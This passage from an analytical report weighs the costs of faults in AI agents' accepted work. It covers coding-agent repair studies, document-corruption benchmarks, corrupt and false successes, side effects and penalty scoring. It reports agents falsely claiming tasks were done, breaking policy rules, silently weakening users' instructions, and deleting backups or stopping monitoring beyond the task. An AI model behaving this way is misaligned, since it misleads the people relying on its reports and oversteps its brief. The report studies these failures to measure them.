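| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
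| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate, perhaps partly because developers repair some agents' work and throw out others'. But the revert figures have two weaknesses. Kraishan searched for revert messages among later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so a revert of somebody else's change to that file would apparently count too. That may be why the revert rate for people is as high as 11.5%. The comparison also mixes different projects. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from projects in the human sample, while Codex alone accounts for 17,756 of the pull requests checked for reverts, so its low rate could reflect the projects that use it. The fix rates are also weak for some agents because they are based on few pull requests. Claude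 Code's 3.2% is two out of 63.

Kraishan also measured churn, defined as the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request had 495 changed lines and people's had 52, so with the same number of later commits, Claude Code would have about a tenth of the churn. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data and adjusted for differences between projects, no agent's churn differed significantly from people's.

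### Who does the repairs

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent that wrote a faulty change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes in the first 30 days, and people opened most of the rest. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that later changed agents' code, but that figure covers at least five months and includes new features and other improvements as well as fixes. Xia and Miller's result falls between the two, with people making slightly more than half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines.

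When an agent repairs faulty code, the fix may take little more of a firm's resources than the review, but someone still has to notice the fault and ask for the fix. If the agent is repairing its own mistake, it also gets credit twice in a count of merged pull requests, once for the faulty change and once for the fix.

Quick repairs may explain part of the higher repair rate. If an agent can fix a small fault in a few minutes, developers may ask for fixes they wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. Agents' code would then be repaired more often than people's code, even if it had no more faults. None of these studies can rule that out.

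People also do some of the corrective work. In Xia and Miller's projects, when agents' share of the code was 10 percentage points larger, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. For commits by people alone, the odds were almost 9% higher. The association may not be causal, since a fast-growing project might have both more agent code and more bugs.

### Warnings, complexity and slower work

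Researchers can also use static analysis, which checks code without running it, to find problems before anyone fixes them. Xia and Miller ran a program that flags insecure patterns. Per changed line, agents' commits introduced 14% more flagged patterns than people's and 51% more of the most severe kind. Agents also added slightly more outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

Kraishan found the reverse, with at least one insecure pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The two studies used different programs and projects, and Kraishan counted pull requests with any finding, while Xia and Miller counted findings per line. Kraishan's rate for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose pull requests were much larger. Neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings.

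Even changes meant to repair faults can add new ones. For *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube on 206 Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and developers merged. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 issues, 89% were "code smells", such as duplicated text or functions that are hard to follow. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity. Almost half of the bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when it reaches that line.

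SonarQube also estimates how long each issue would take to clean up. The total for all 1,210 fixes is about 145 hours, or 7 minutes per fix. That would subtract little from the value of a bug fix, but it doesn't include any harm the bugs caused while the code was in use. Cynthia and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the 7 minutes includes some cleanup that human-written fixes would also have needed.

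Small issues may do more harm when they build up. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares how 806 open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with how similar projects that didn't adopt it changed over the same months. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by about 42%.

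He and colleagues then tested whether the extra complexity and warnings slowed the projects down. They found that projects added fewer lines of code after both had risen. If that is right, some of the harm from accepted work appears as slower progress on later tasks. A ledger that counts only defects would omit this harm, because no single change is at fault and nobody reports a failure.

The result may not carry over to companies or to newer tools. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default way of working only in February 2025. The adoption date is when someone first added a Cursor settings file, which doesn't show how much anyone used Cursor afterwards. A burst of activity followed by a lull could partly be people trying out a new tool.

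### A company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm that used newer models. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The researchers estimate that AI multiplied this rate by 1.5 to 2.

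The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise for developers who started using AI. This is reassuring, but the measure understates the revert rate when output is growing, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes a month after merging them. If they merge 1,000 changes one month and 1,250 the next, the 20 reverts make up only 1.6% of the second month's total. The measure also doesn't show whose work the reverts undid.

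Bug fixes grew faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. AI may have been introducing more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones, which would be a benefit. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the company's bug reports.

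They did check whether developers had to fix their own AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work. But developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference is probably because they were busier. The test is crude because it counts fixes unrelated to the change, and developers opened a fix within a week of almost half of all changes.

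Meanwhile, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert rate may have stayed flat because automated reviewers caught as much as people did, because the human reviews that disappeared would have caught little, or because more faults are in use that nobody has found yet. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

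Other organizations show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations working on AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI use. The rate for pull requests with visible AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on both kinds of pull request. A defect rate from 2024 or 2025 may therefore be too low for code that gets today's lighter review.

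### How fair the comparisons are

The "human" code in these studies includes some AI work. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 pull requests from their human group and estimated that AI had written the code or the description in 5.5%. That is too few to matter much. If agents' code needed 1.5 times as many repairs as human code, having 5.5% agent code in the human group would lower the measured ratio only to 1.46.

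The problem grows as people use more AI. If half of the "human" code came from agents, the measured ratio would be 1.2. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, so there is almost no human baseline from the same months. Studies of new models may have to compare one agent with another, or use a baseline from before agents arrived.

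Agents and people also do different work. Kraishan suggests that developers may give agents small, well-specified tasks, and Rahman and colleagues found that supervised agents' code is more often in new files and test files, which people tend to change later. If agents get easier jobs, their repair rate understates how many more faults they would cause than people on the same jobs. Comparing code within one project doesn't solve this, since tasks can differ there too. A firm could solve it by randomly assigning suitable tasks to agents or people and tracking both sets of changes.

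Projects also vary so much that an average may be a poor guide to any one of them. In one project in Rahman and colleagues' data, later commits changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by people. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Both projects had few lines to compare, but a firm will learn more from measuring its own code than from the pooled ratio.

Most of the follow-up windows are short. A 30-day window would miss the billing fault, which took three months to surface, and a 90-day window might miss it too. Xia and Miller followed some code for a year, but agents' code in their data tends to be younger than people's. Requiring longer follow-up can also change which code is in the study. When Rahman and colleagues required eight months, Devin's hazard ratio across projects rose from 0.90 to 1.70 because the rule removed the enormous pull request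 and about a third of Devin's other lines.

The models are old as well. The AIDev pull requests date from before August 2025, and the Cursor study is from about the same period. Even the newest data, from Xia and Miller and from the company, stop in the spring of 2026. The agents that developers choose have changed too. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, and 724 of its 780 pull requests were in one project. The existing figures can't show how well code from newer models performs after it is merged.

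Finally, nearly all the evidence comes from open-source projects. Anyone can inspect their code, but these projects rarely have invoices to correct or a support desk that records complaints. The one company in this research had customers, but the researchers saw only its code and its use of AI tools.

### From repairs to losses

These studies can help estimate how many more faults agents' accepted work contains than people's, which is one part of the loss term. The data on verified fixes come closest to measuring this because they count whole changes and link each repair to its cause. In those data, the gap is about 1.3 faults per hundred merges.

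In the billing example, an agent's patch had saved the firm $540 by the day it was merged. If every patch saved that much and the only extra faults were those 1.3 per hundred, each fault would have to cost about $40,000 to cancel the saving. The billing fault cost $6,000, so agents would save the firm far more than the extra faults cost it.

But the gap of 1.3 faults per hundred merges counts only faults that someone found and repaired within 30 days. If each fault loses $6,000, the full gap would have to be nine per hundred, about seven times as large, to cancel the saving. These studies don't rule that out, but it seems unlikely for ordinary bugs because most fixes arrived quickly. A firm could check by auditing older changes.

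The studies provide much less information about how much work and damage each fault causes. The project history records when the code was merged and when it was repaired, which shows roughly how long the fault was in use, but it doesn't record how many hours people spent looking for the cause or how much damage the fault did per day. None of these counts distinguishes a one-line correction to a misspelled label from a one-line correction to the billing code, or a fault that a developer caught an hour after the merge from one that had already reached customers.

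Records of production incidents could fill this gap, but it is easy to blame AI for the wrong thing. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that some of the outages of November 2026 happened because companies were rushing to install patches for security flaws that AI had found. AI contributed to those outages by finding flaws, which is different from writing code that fails. In the same month, Microsoft's online office services went down for about a day, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI. Both followed routine changes that existing safeguards failed to catch or contain.

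An incident can enter the loss term only if the record identifies the change that caused it, who or what wrote that change, what checks it passed, and how much harm the failure did. Calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of AI-written changes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report that four in five organizations had suffered outages because of AI code. Even if that figure is accurate, an organization with one brief outage in 10,000 AI-written changes counts the same as one with a serious outage every week.

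## Silent errors in documents, analysis and research

Code repairs leave a history, but when someone finds a wrong figure in a report, they usually just correct the file, and nothing links the correction to whoever made the mistake. Contracts and spreadsheets also rarely come with tests. To measure harm from silent errors in this kind of work, researchers need another way to determine the correct result.

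### Twenty edits that should change nothing

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a way that doesn't require experts to write model answers. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which came out of Microsoft Research in April 2026, uses pairs of edits that cancel each other out. One test starts with the accounts ledger of a non-profit organization:

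1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original. If the model made no mistakes, the contents match.
4. The model starts on a different pair of edits, working from the ledger it has just produced, errors included. The test ends after ten pairs, or 20 interactions.

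The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes to crystallography files, and each has its own comparison program. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it. Laban and colleagues also tried having GPT 5.4 rate how closely two documents matched. On the harder cases, its ratings correlated only 0.47 with the programs' scores, and AI raters tended to score damaged documents too high.

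The scores below are the percentage of content that survived. A serious error is a single pair of edits that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a serious error by interaction 2 | By interaction 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
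| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 71.5% |

The best three models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models in the study was about 50%. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the only kind for which most models (17 of 19) were ready.

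The two-interaction scores don't predict later performance well. GPT 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 after the first pair of edits but 16 points behind by the end. A firm that tries out an agent for an afternoon sees something like these early scores.

Serious errors caused more than 80% of the damage to documents for every model. The edits in between were nearly perfect, so someone who spot-checks one edit will probably find nothing wrong. The weakest models mostly deleted content, which a reviewer may notice because the file is shorter. But with the two Claude 4.6 models, about three-quarters of the damage was content that was still there but wrong.

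### How much the test resembles ordinary work

A chain of reversals may exaggerate the damage, since people rarely split a ledger only to merge it again. Laban and colleagues tested part of this objection by having four models repeat a single pair of edits ten times. GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Varied edits, which are common in ordinary work, therefore did more damage than repeated ones.

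That doesn't fully answer the objection, because both versions of the test reverse every edit. Someone who only wanted the ledger split would never see the errors the model makes when merging it. The score covers each pair of edits, so it can't show which edit introduced the errors. If both contribute equally, GPT 5.4's loss of 5.7 points on the first pair is just under three points per edit.

Most of the edits also rework the whole document. In a separate test with GPT 5.2, edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying scored worse than edits to individual passages, and many everyday requests are of the second, easier kind. Nobody checks the document between edits. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure task success, and said that commercial systems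 can add checks and specialized tools. Scores fell slightly when the researchers added tools themselves (from 71.5 to 68.3 for GPT 5.4), but their setup was basic.

Other features of the test also make it too easy. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the edit, which left less to reverse. The documents are also short. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but 60% in documents of 10,000 tokens.

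So 25% is a bad estimate of the damage in ordinary use. The rate of serious errors on the first pair is probably closer to what a firm needs. Suppose two edits together save two hours, net of running the model and checking its work, and nobody notices the damage when it happens. At GPT 5.4's rate of 13.9%, the break-even loss is 2 ÷ 0.139, or about 14 hours per damaged document. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6.5%, it is about 31 hours. The loss from a garbled playlist will be smaller than that, but the loss from a garbled ledger might be much larger. Both error rates also include errors that people would have made, since Laban and colleagues tested only models.

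Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. The older results suggest these models would score much higher, because GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

Some newer models have a different problem, in that they change what the user asked for. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted the drafts that weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but a reviewer will catch them only by comparing the draft with the instructions, because the altered clause looks reasonable on its own.

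### The right result by the wrong route

The work can also go wrong in ways that the finished product doesn't show. Suppose an airline's agent must confirm that a ticket is refundable before it refunds the customer. If the agent skips the check and the ticket happens to be refundable, the database still ends up correct. This is a corrupt success, meaning that the final state passes although the agent broke a rule along the way. In a false success, the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

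Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for corrupt successes on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark in the harness study. They required each successful run to meet six further conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one condition, depending on the model and the type of task. The results for retail tasks were:

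| Model | Right final state | Right final state and all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the usual measure but lower on the stricter one. GPT-5 also served as the judge, so it judged its own runs as well as the other models'. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% to 95% of those judgments for each model. This review is a good check on false alarms, but it can't reveal violations that the judge missed, including any in GPT-5's own runs.

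These models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. *BABA-Bench* (October 2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 46.7% of 1,974 runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 33.8% of all runs. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of those, so it completed about 52% of all cases without breaking a rule. Rule-breaking was more common in completed runs on hard cases (45%) than on easy ones (11%).

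The loss from a corrupt success depends on which rule the agent broke. Cao and colleagues count every violation equally, but acknowledge that weighting by risk would be better. In 128 of 140 runs in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a Claude model broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Such a breach may not change the outcome, and the loss may well be zero. The rule that agents broke most often in *BABA-Bench* protects patients' privacy, and a patient whose records went to the wrong person has lost something even if the insurance claim succeeds. Before a firm uses a rate of corrupt success to calculate net value, it has to put a price on a breach of each rule.

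Skipping a check can also do no harm on one run but cause a loss on a later one. If 2% of refund requests are for non-refundable tickets, an agent that never checks whether a ticket is refundable will look fine in 98 cases out of 100. The firm should either assign the full loss to each of the two bad runs and nothing to the rest, or assign the average loss to every run, but not both, because that would count the losses twice.

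### Jobs that the agent says it finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined false success in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight model families, comparing the agent's last message with the benchmark's record of whether the task had succeeded. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming success, and another 361 ended with a message too ambiguous to classify.

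Advani reports false successes as a share of failures. Someone who relies on the agent's word needs to know something else, namely how often the job isn't done when the agent says it is. His counts give a rough answer, if we assume that the agent reported every successful run as complete:

| Type of task | Runs | False successes as a share of failures | As a share of runs reported complete |
|---|---|---|---|
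| Airline | 1,797 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, which may be why so few false claims went undetected. Advani treats this explanation cautiously because only one type of task allowed such checks, and it differed from the others in other ways. If the explanation is right, an easy remedy is to show customers the actual state of their order rather than have an AI judge decide from the transcript, since the judges in his tests mostly accepted confidently worded claims.

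The share of failures that a model reports as successes is also a bad way to compare models. It ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but a higher share doesn't always mean more false reports. A model that fails on 2% of tasks and reports half of those failures as successes gives a false report on 1% of tasks, while one that fails on 20% and reports a tenth of them as successes gives a false report on 2%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and payments, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures in which they reported a status. Those runs used much older models, such as GPT-4o.

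A pass/fail score gives a corrupt success the same one point as a clean success, and a false success the same zero as an honest failure. The difference between the last two is easy to miss because the score records both as failures. But a customer who is told "I can't do that" can ask for a person, while one who is told that a refund is on its way waits two weeks before calling and may have missed a deadline by then. A firm without the benchmark's hidden record would have counted the false success as a closed case.

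### The cloud bill and the backups

An agent can do the job properly and honestly and still damage something else. *Why Cloud Agent Evals Need Side-Effect Measurement* (2026) gives an invented example as part of a pitch for an auditing service. A firm tells an agent to reduce its spending on rented computers. The agent finds one idle machine and deletes it, as the firm wanted, but it also deletes the backup logs, stops the monitoring system and changes a security rule that other services share. The bill goes down, so the task counts as a success.

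In the proposed audit, somebody lists the resources that the agent should leave alone before the run starts. A program records their state before and after the run and reports every difference. In the example, it finds that three protected resources changed. The same idea works for documents. *WordInferBench* (2026) checks whether an agent made the right edit to a Word file and, separately, whether it left the rest of the file alone.

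A firm needs the damage rate next to the success rate because neither is much use alone. Suppose a completed task is worth $500, a run that causes damage loses $3,000 on average, and three agents each do 100 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Runs with damage | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Tasks completed without damage | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Value of completed tasks | $45,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
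| Loss from damage | −$60,000 | −$6,000 | −$36,000 |
| Net value | −$15,000 | $34,000 | $4,000 |

Agent A has the highest success rate but is the only one that loses money. It would beat agent B only if damage cost less than about $280 per run. Agents B and C look identical whether the firm counts all completed tasks or only those completed without damage. They differ in that 11 of agent C's 12 damaging runs also failed at the task. Most evaluators would set those runs aside as failures and not count the deleted backups.

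Even a damage rate counts only runs, so stopping the monitoring for a minute counts the same as deleting the backups. Backups are also hard to price because losing them costs nothing until someone needs them. If the idle machine cost $1,200 a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that the firm will need the backups to avoid a $200,000 loss, then the agent saved $1,200 a year but created an expected loss of $2,000 a year. In 99 years out of 100, only the saving will appear in the accounts. The audit would catch the deletion on the first day if somebody had put the backups on the list.

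### Research that other people build on

Every method so far depends on a known right answer, whether that is the original ledger, the database or the list of things that shouldn't change. Research usually has no such answer, because its purpose is to find one. There are exceptions, such as proofs that a computer can check, but acceptance of most experiments and analyses depends on reviewers who read a paper and decide whether it looks right. Reviewers can miss a lot, as the AI reviewers in the ProReviewer tests did.

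A paper that is wrong but looks sound can waste the time of everyone who builds on it, so the loss depends on how many people do. Suppose an agent saves a laboratory 100 hours per paper, but one paper in 20 has a serious error that gets through review and that a human author wouldn't have made. The agent then saves time overall only if each wrong paper wastes less than 2,000 hours on average (100 ÷ 0.05), which is equivalent to five follow-up projects of 400 hours each. Many papers never lead to a follow-up project, so their errors waste almost no time, but an error in a single popular paper could cancel the savings from dozens of sound ones.

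Popular results get the most scrutiny, because a team that builds on a wrong result should notice when its own experiment fails. This limits the harm if the error is easy to find. If teams try one after another, and each has a 30% chance of finding the error and publishing the correction, a little over three teams on average waste a total of about 1,300 hours, and the agent is still worth using. If the chance is 5%, the average is 20 teams and 8,000 hours, four times the break-even loss. Subtle errors therefore do more harm, both because reviewers miss them more often and because they then take longer to find. If the teams all start at once, the first correction comes too late for the rest. A team whose follow-up fails may also blame its own methods and publish nothing.

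Wrong negative results may be worse in this respect. If an agent runs a flawed experiment and reports that a promising treatment doesn't work, other researchers will sensibly leave it alone. They won't waste 400 hours on it, but they won't find the error either. Whatever value the treatment would have had is lost, and that loss won't appear in any count of failed projects or retracted papers.

Having agents do the follow-up work would make each wasted project cheaper, but it wouldn't necessarily expose the error sooner. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers planted a wrong name in information that AI agents were passing along a chain. After three more hand-offs, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. When the researchers left the correct name in place, it survived about as often. Nothing else in the messages could have helped the agents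 detect the error, but someone reading a summary of a paper often has the same problem and has to check the data.

Going back to the data also takes time, so it makes sense to do it for results that someone is about to use. Suppose that repeating the key analysis takes 40 hours and one paper in 20 is wrong. With 8,000 hours at stake, the expected loss is 400 hours, so the check saves time overall if it catches more than 10% of the errors. With easier errors and 1,300 hours at stake, it has to catch about 60% of them. The check probably isn't worth doing for a paper that nobody plans to build on.

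## Scoring that subtracts points for harm

Pass/fail scoring gives an agent zero points whether it declines a task or gets it wrong, however much damage the error does. A firm or laboratory that can estimate the cost of an error can subtract it from the scores it uses to compare agents. Exam boards dealt with a milder version of this problem long ago by deducting marks for wrong answers.

### Negative marking

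Someone who picks at random among N options is right one time in N. Under negative marking, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong choice loses 1/(N − 1). The expected score of a blind guess is then

1/N − (N − 1)/N × 1/(N − 1) = 0

On a question with four options, a wrong choice loses a third of a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists exams that penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

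This penalty only cancels the gain from blind guessing. A candidate who can rule out one of four options still gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing among the other three. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried negative marking on 31 language models and found that it ranked the models much as accuracy did. That isn't surprising, because with four options a model should answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

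A larger penalty demands more confidence. Let k be the penalty ratio, the points lost for a wrong result for each point earned by a right one. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > k/(k + 1)

The threshold is 50% at k = 1, 80% at k = 4 and 90% at k = 9. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving nothing for a wrong answer and k/(k + 1) of a point for abstaining.

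### Why scores without penalties reward guessing

At k = 0 the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may rate it below an answer that contains factual errors.

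A later version of the argument includes an example with real models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

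GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini in the first test, but it scores higher once each wrong answer subtracts more than about 0.08 of a point. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer.

Judging by accuracy alone can also make a useful fix look harmful. The researchers had four newer models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers differed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score at k = 1 from 0.43 to 0.52.

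The argument shows what the usual scores reward, but not how many false answers those rewards have caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. Better scoring might therefore reduce false answers by less than they hope. This matters little to someone choosing between agents, because a ranking that ignores the harm errors cause is misleading whatever the source of the errors.

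### One hundred tasks

Suppose two agents each receive the same 100 tasks. Agent A attempts them all and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Agent B gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 35. Their scores are 70 − 30k and 60 − 5k:

| Penalty ratio (k) | Confidence needed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 29% | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 55 |
| 4 | 80% | −50 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 15 |

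Agent A has higher accuracy, but agent B scores higher once k exceeds 0.4, which follows from the threshold rule. Agent A has 10 more right results and 25 more wrong ones than agent B. If the agents differ only in that A never abstains, A was right on 10 of the 35 tasks that B declined, or 29%. Attempting those tasks raises the score only if the threshold is below 29%, which means a k below 0.4.

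An agent that declines everything scores zero. Agent A does worse than that once k passes 2.3, and agent B once k passes 12.

### A penalty for agents' work

A wrong exam answer always loses the same number of points, but the harm from an agent's wrong result depends on whether a reviewer catches it. Abstaining also has a downside.

In the billing example, a sound patch gains the firm $540, and a faulty one loses $60 if the reviewer catches it and $5,460 if not. Suppose that an agent that abstains before review loses only the $10 for the run, and that the reviewer misses 20% of faulty patches. The average loss from a faulty patch is then

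0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $5,460 = $1,140

To convert dollars into points, the firm sets abstaining at zero and a right result at one. A sound patch leaves the firm $550 better off than abstaining would, and a faulty one leaves it $1,130 worse off on average, so k is 1,130 ÷ 550, or about 2.1. In general,

k = (average loss from a wrong result − cost of abstaining) ÷ (gain from a right result + cost of abstaining)

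| Review | Average loss from a faulty patch | k | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every faulty patch | $60 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Misses 20% | $1,140 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Misses 60% | $3,300 | 6.0 | 86% |
| No review | $5,410 | 9.0 | 90% |

The right penalty for the same patch can therefore range from less than a tenth of a point to nine points, depending on the review. With perfect review, the agent should attempt almost anything, because a failure costs only $60. Without review, it should hand back any patch it is less than 90% sure of.

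Other costs change k. If the reviewer also rejects one sound patch in ten, a right result is worth less and k rises from 2.1 to 2.3. If developers' own patches have a 5% chance of causing the same $6,000 of harm, handing them the task is riskier and k falls to 1.3. If the agent gives up late and a developer needs an hour to understand what it did, k falls to 1.6. The value of k shows how sure the agent should be before it attempts a particular task, whereas the break-even loss shows whether the agent is worth using at all.

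The calculation assumes that an agent that abstains changes nothing. That is true of an exam candidate who skips a question, but an agent may have edited half the files or emailed a customer before it stops. Ravikumar limits his proposals to tasks with a single discrete answer for a similar reason, since multi-step work has no single moment when the model commits to an answer. For such work, a firm should score the state the agent leaves behind instead of giving every abstention the same score.

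### Net benefit in medicine

Many firms can't say what an average fault costs them. Medical researchers have the same difficulty, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the profit from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which gets the exchange rate from people's answers to an easier question, how likely a disease would have to be before they would act.

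*Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20%, the two choices are equally good for him. A one-in-five chance of finding a cancer must therefore balance a four-in-five chance of an unnecessary biopsy, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With t as the threshold and n as the number of patients,

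net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men get a biopsy because of a test result, and 100 of those 300 have cancer. At a 20% threshold, each of the 200 unnecessary biopsies subtracts a quarter of a point. The net benefit is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, the same as finding 50 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies.

The penalty score has the same form as net benefit, with sound accepted work in place of true positives, faulty accepted work in place of false positives, and k in place of t/(1 − t). Agent B's 40 points at k = 4 are a net benefit of 0.40 per task. The thresholds differ because an unnecessary biopsy does less harm than a missed cancer, whereas merging a faulty patch usually does more harm than declining a sound one.

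A manager who can't price a fault may still be able to say how sure she would need to be to merge an unreviewed patch. If she says 95%, her k is 19. The k calculated from the billing figures is only 9 for unreviewed work, so she is either counting losses missing from those figures, such as customers who cancel, or being more cautious than they justify. Asking both questions is an easy way to find out which.

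### Penalties in use

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used k = 4 to test three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. Each system received the same 1,000 documents and answered the same 1,000 questions three times. The documents didn't contain answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers counted any answer to those 18 as wrong, even if it was true, because the system should have relied on the documents.

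| System | Accuracy | Declined | Answered when the documents had no answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 4 | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
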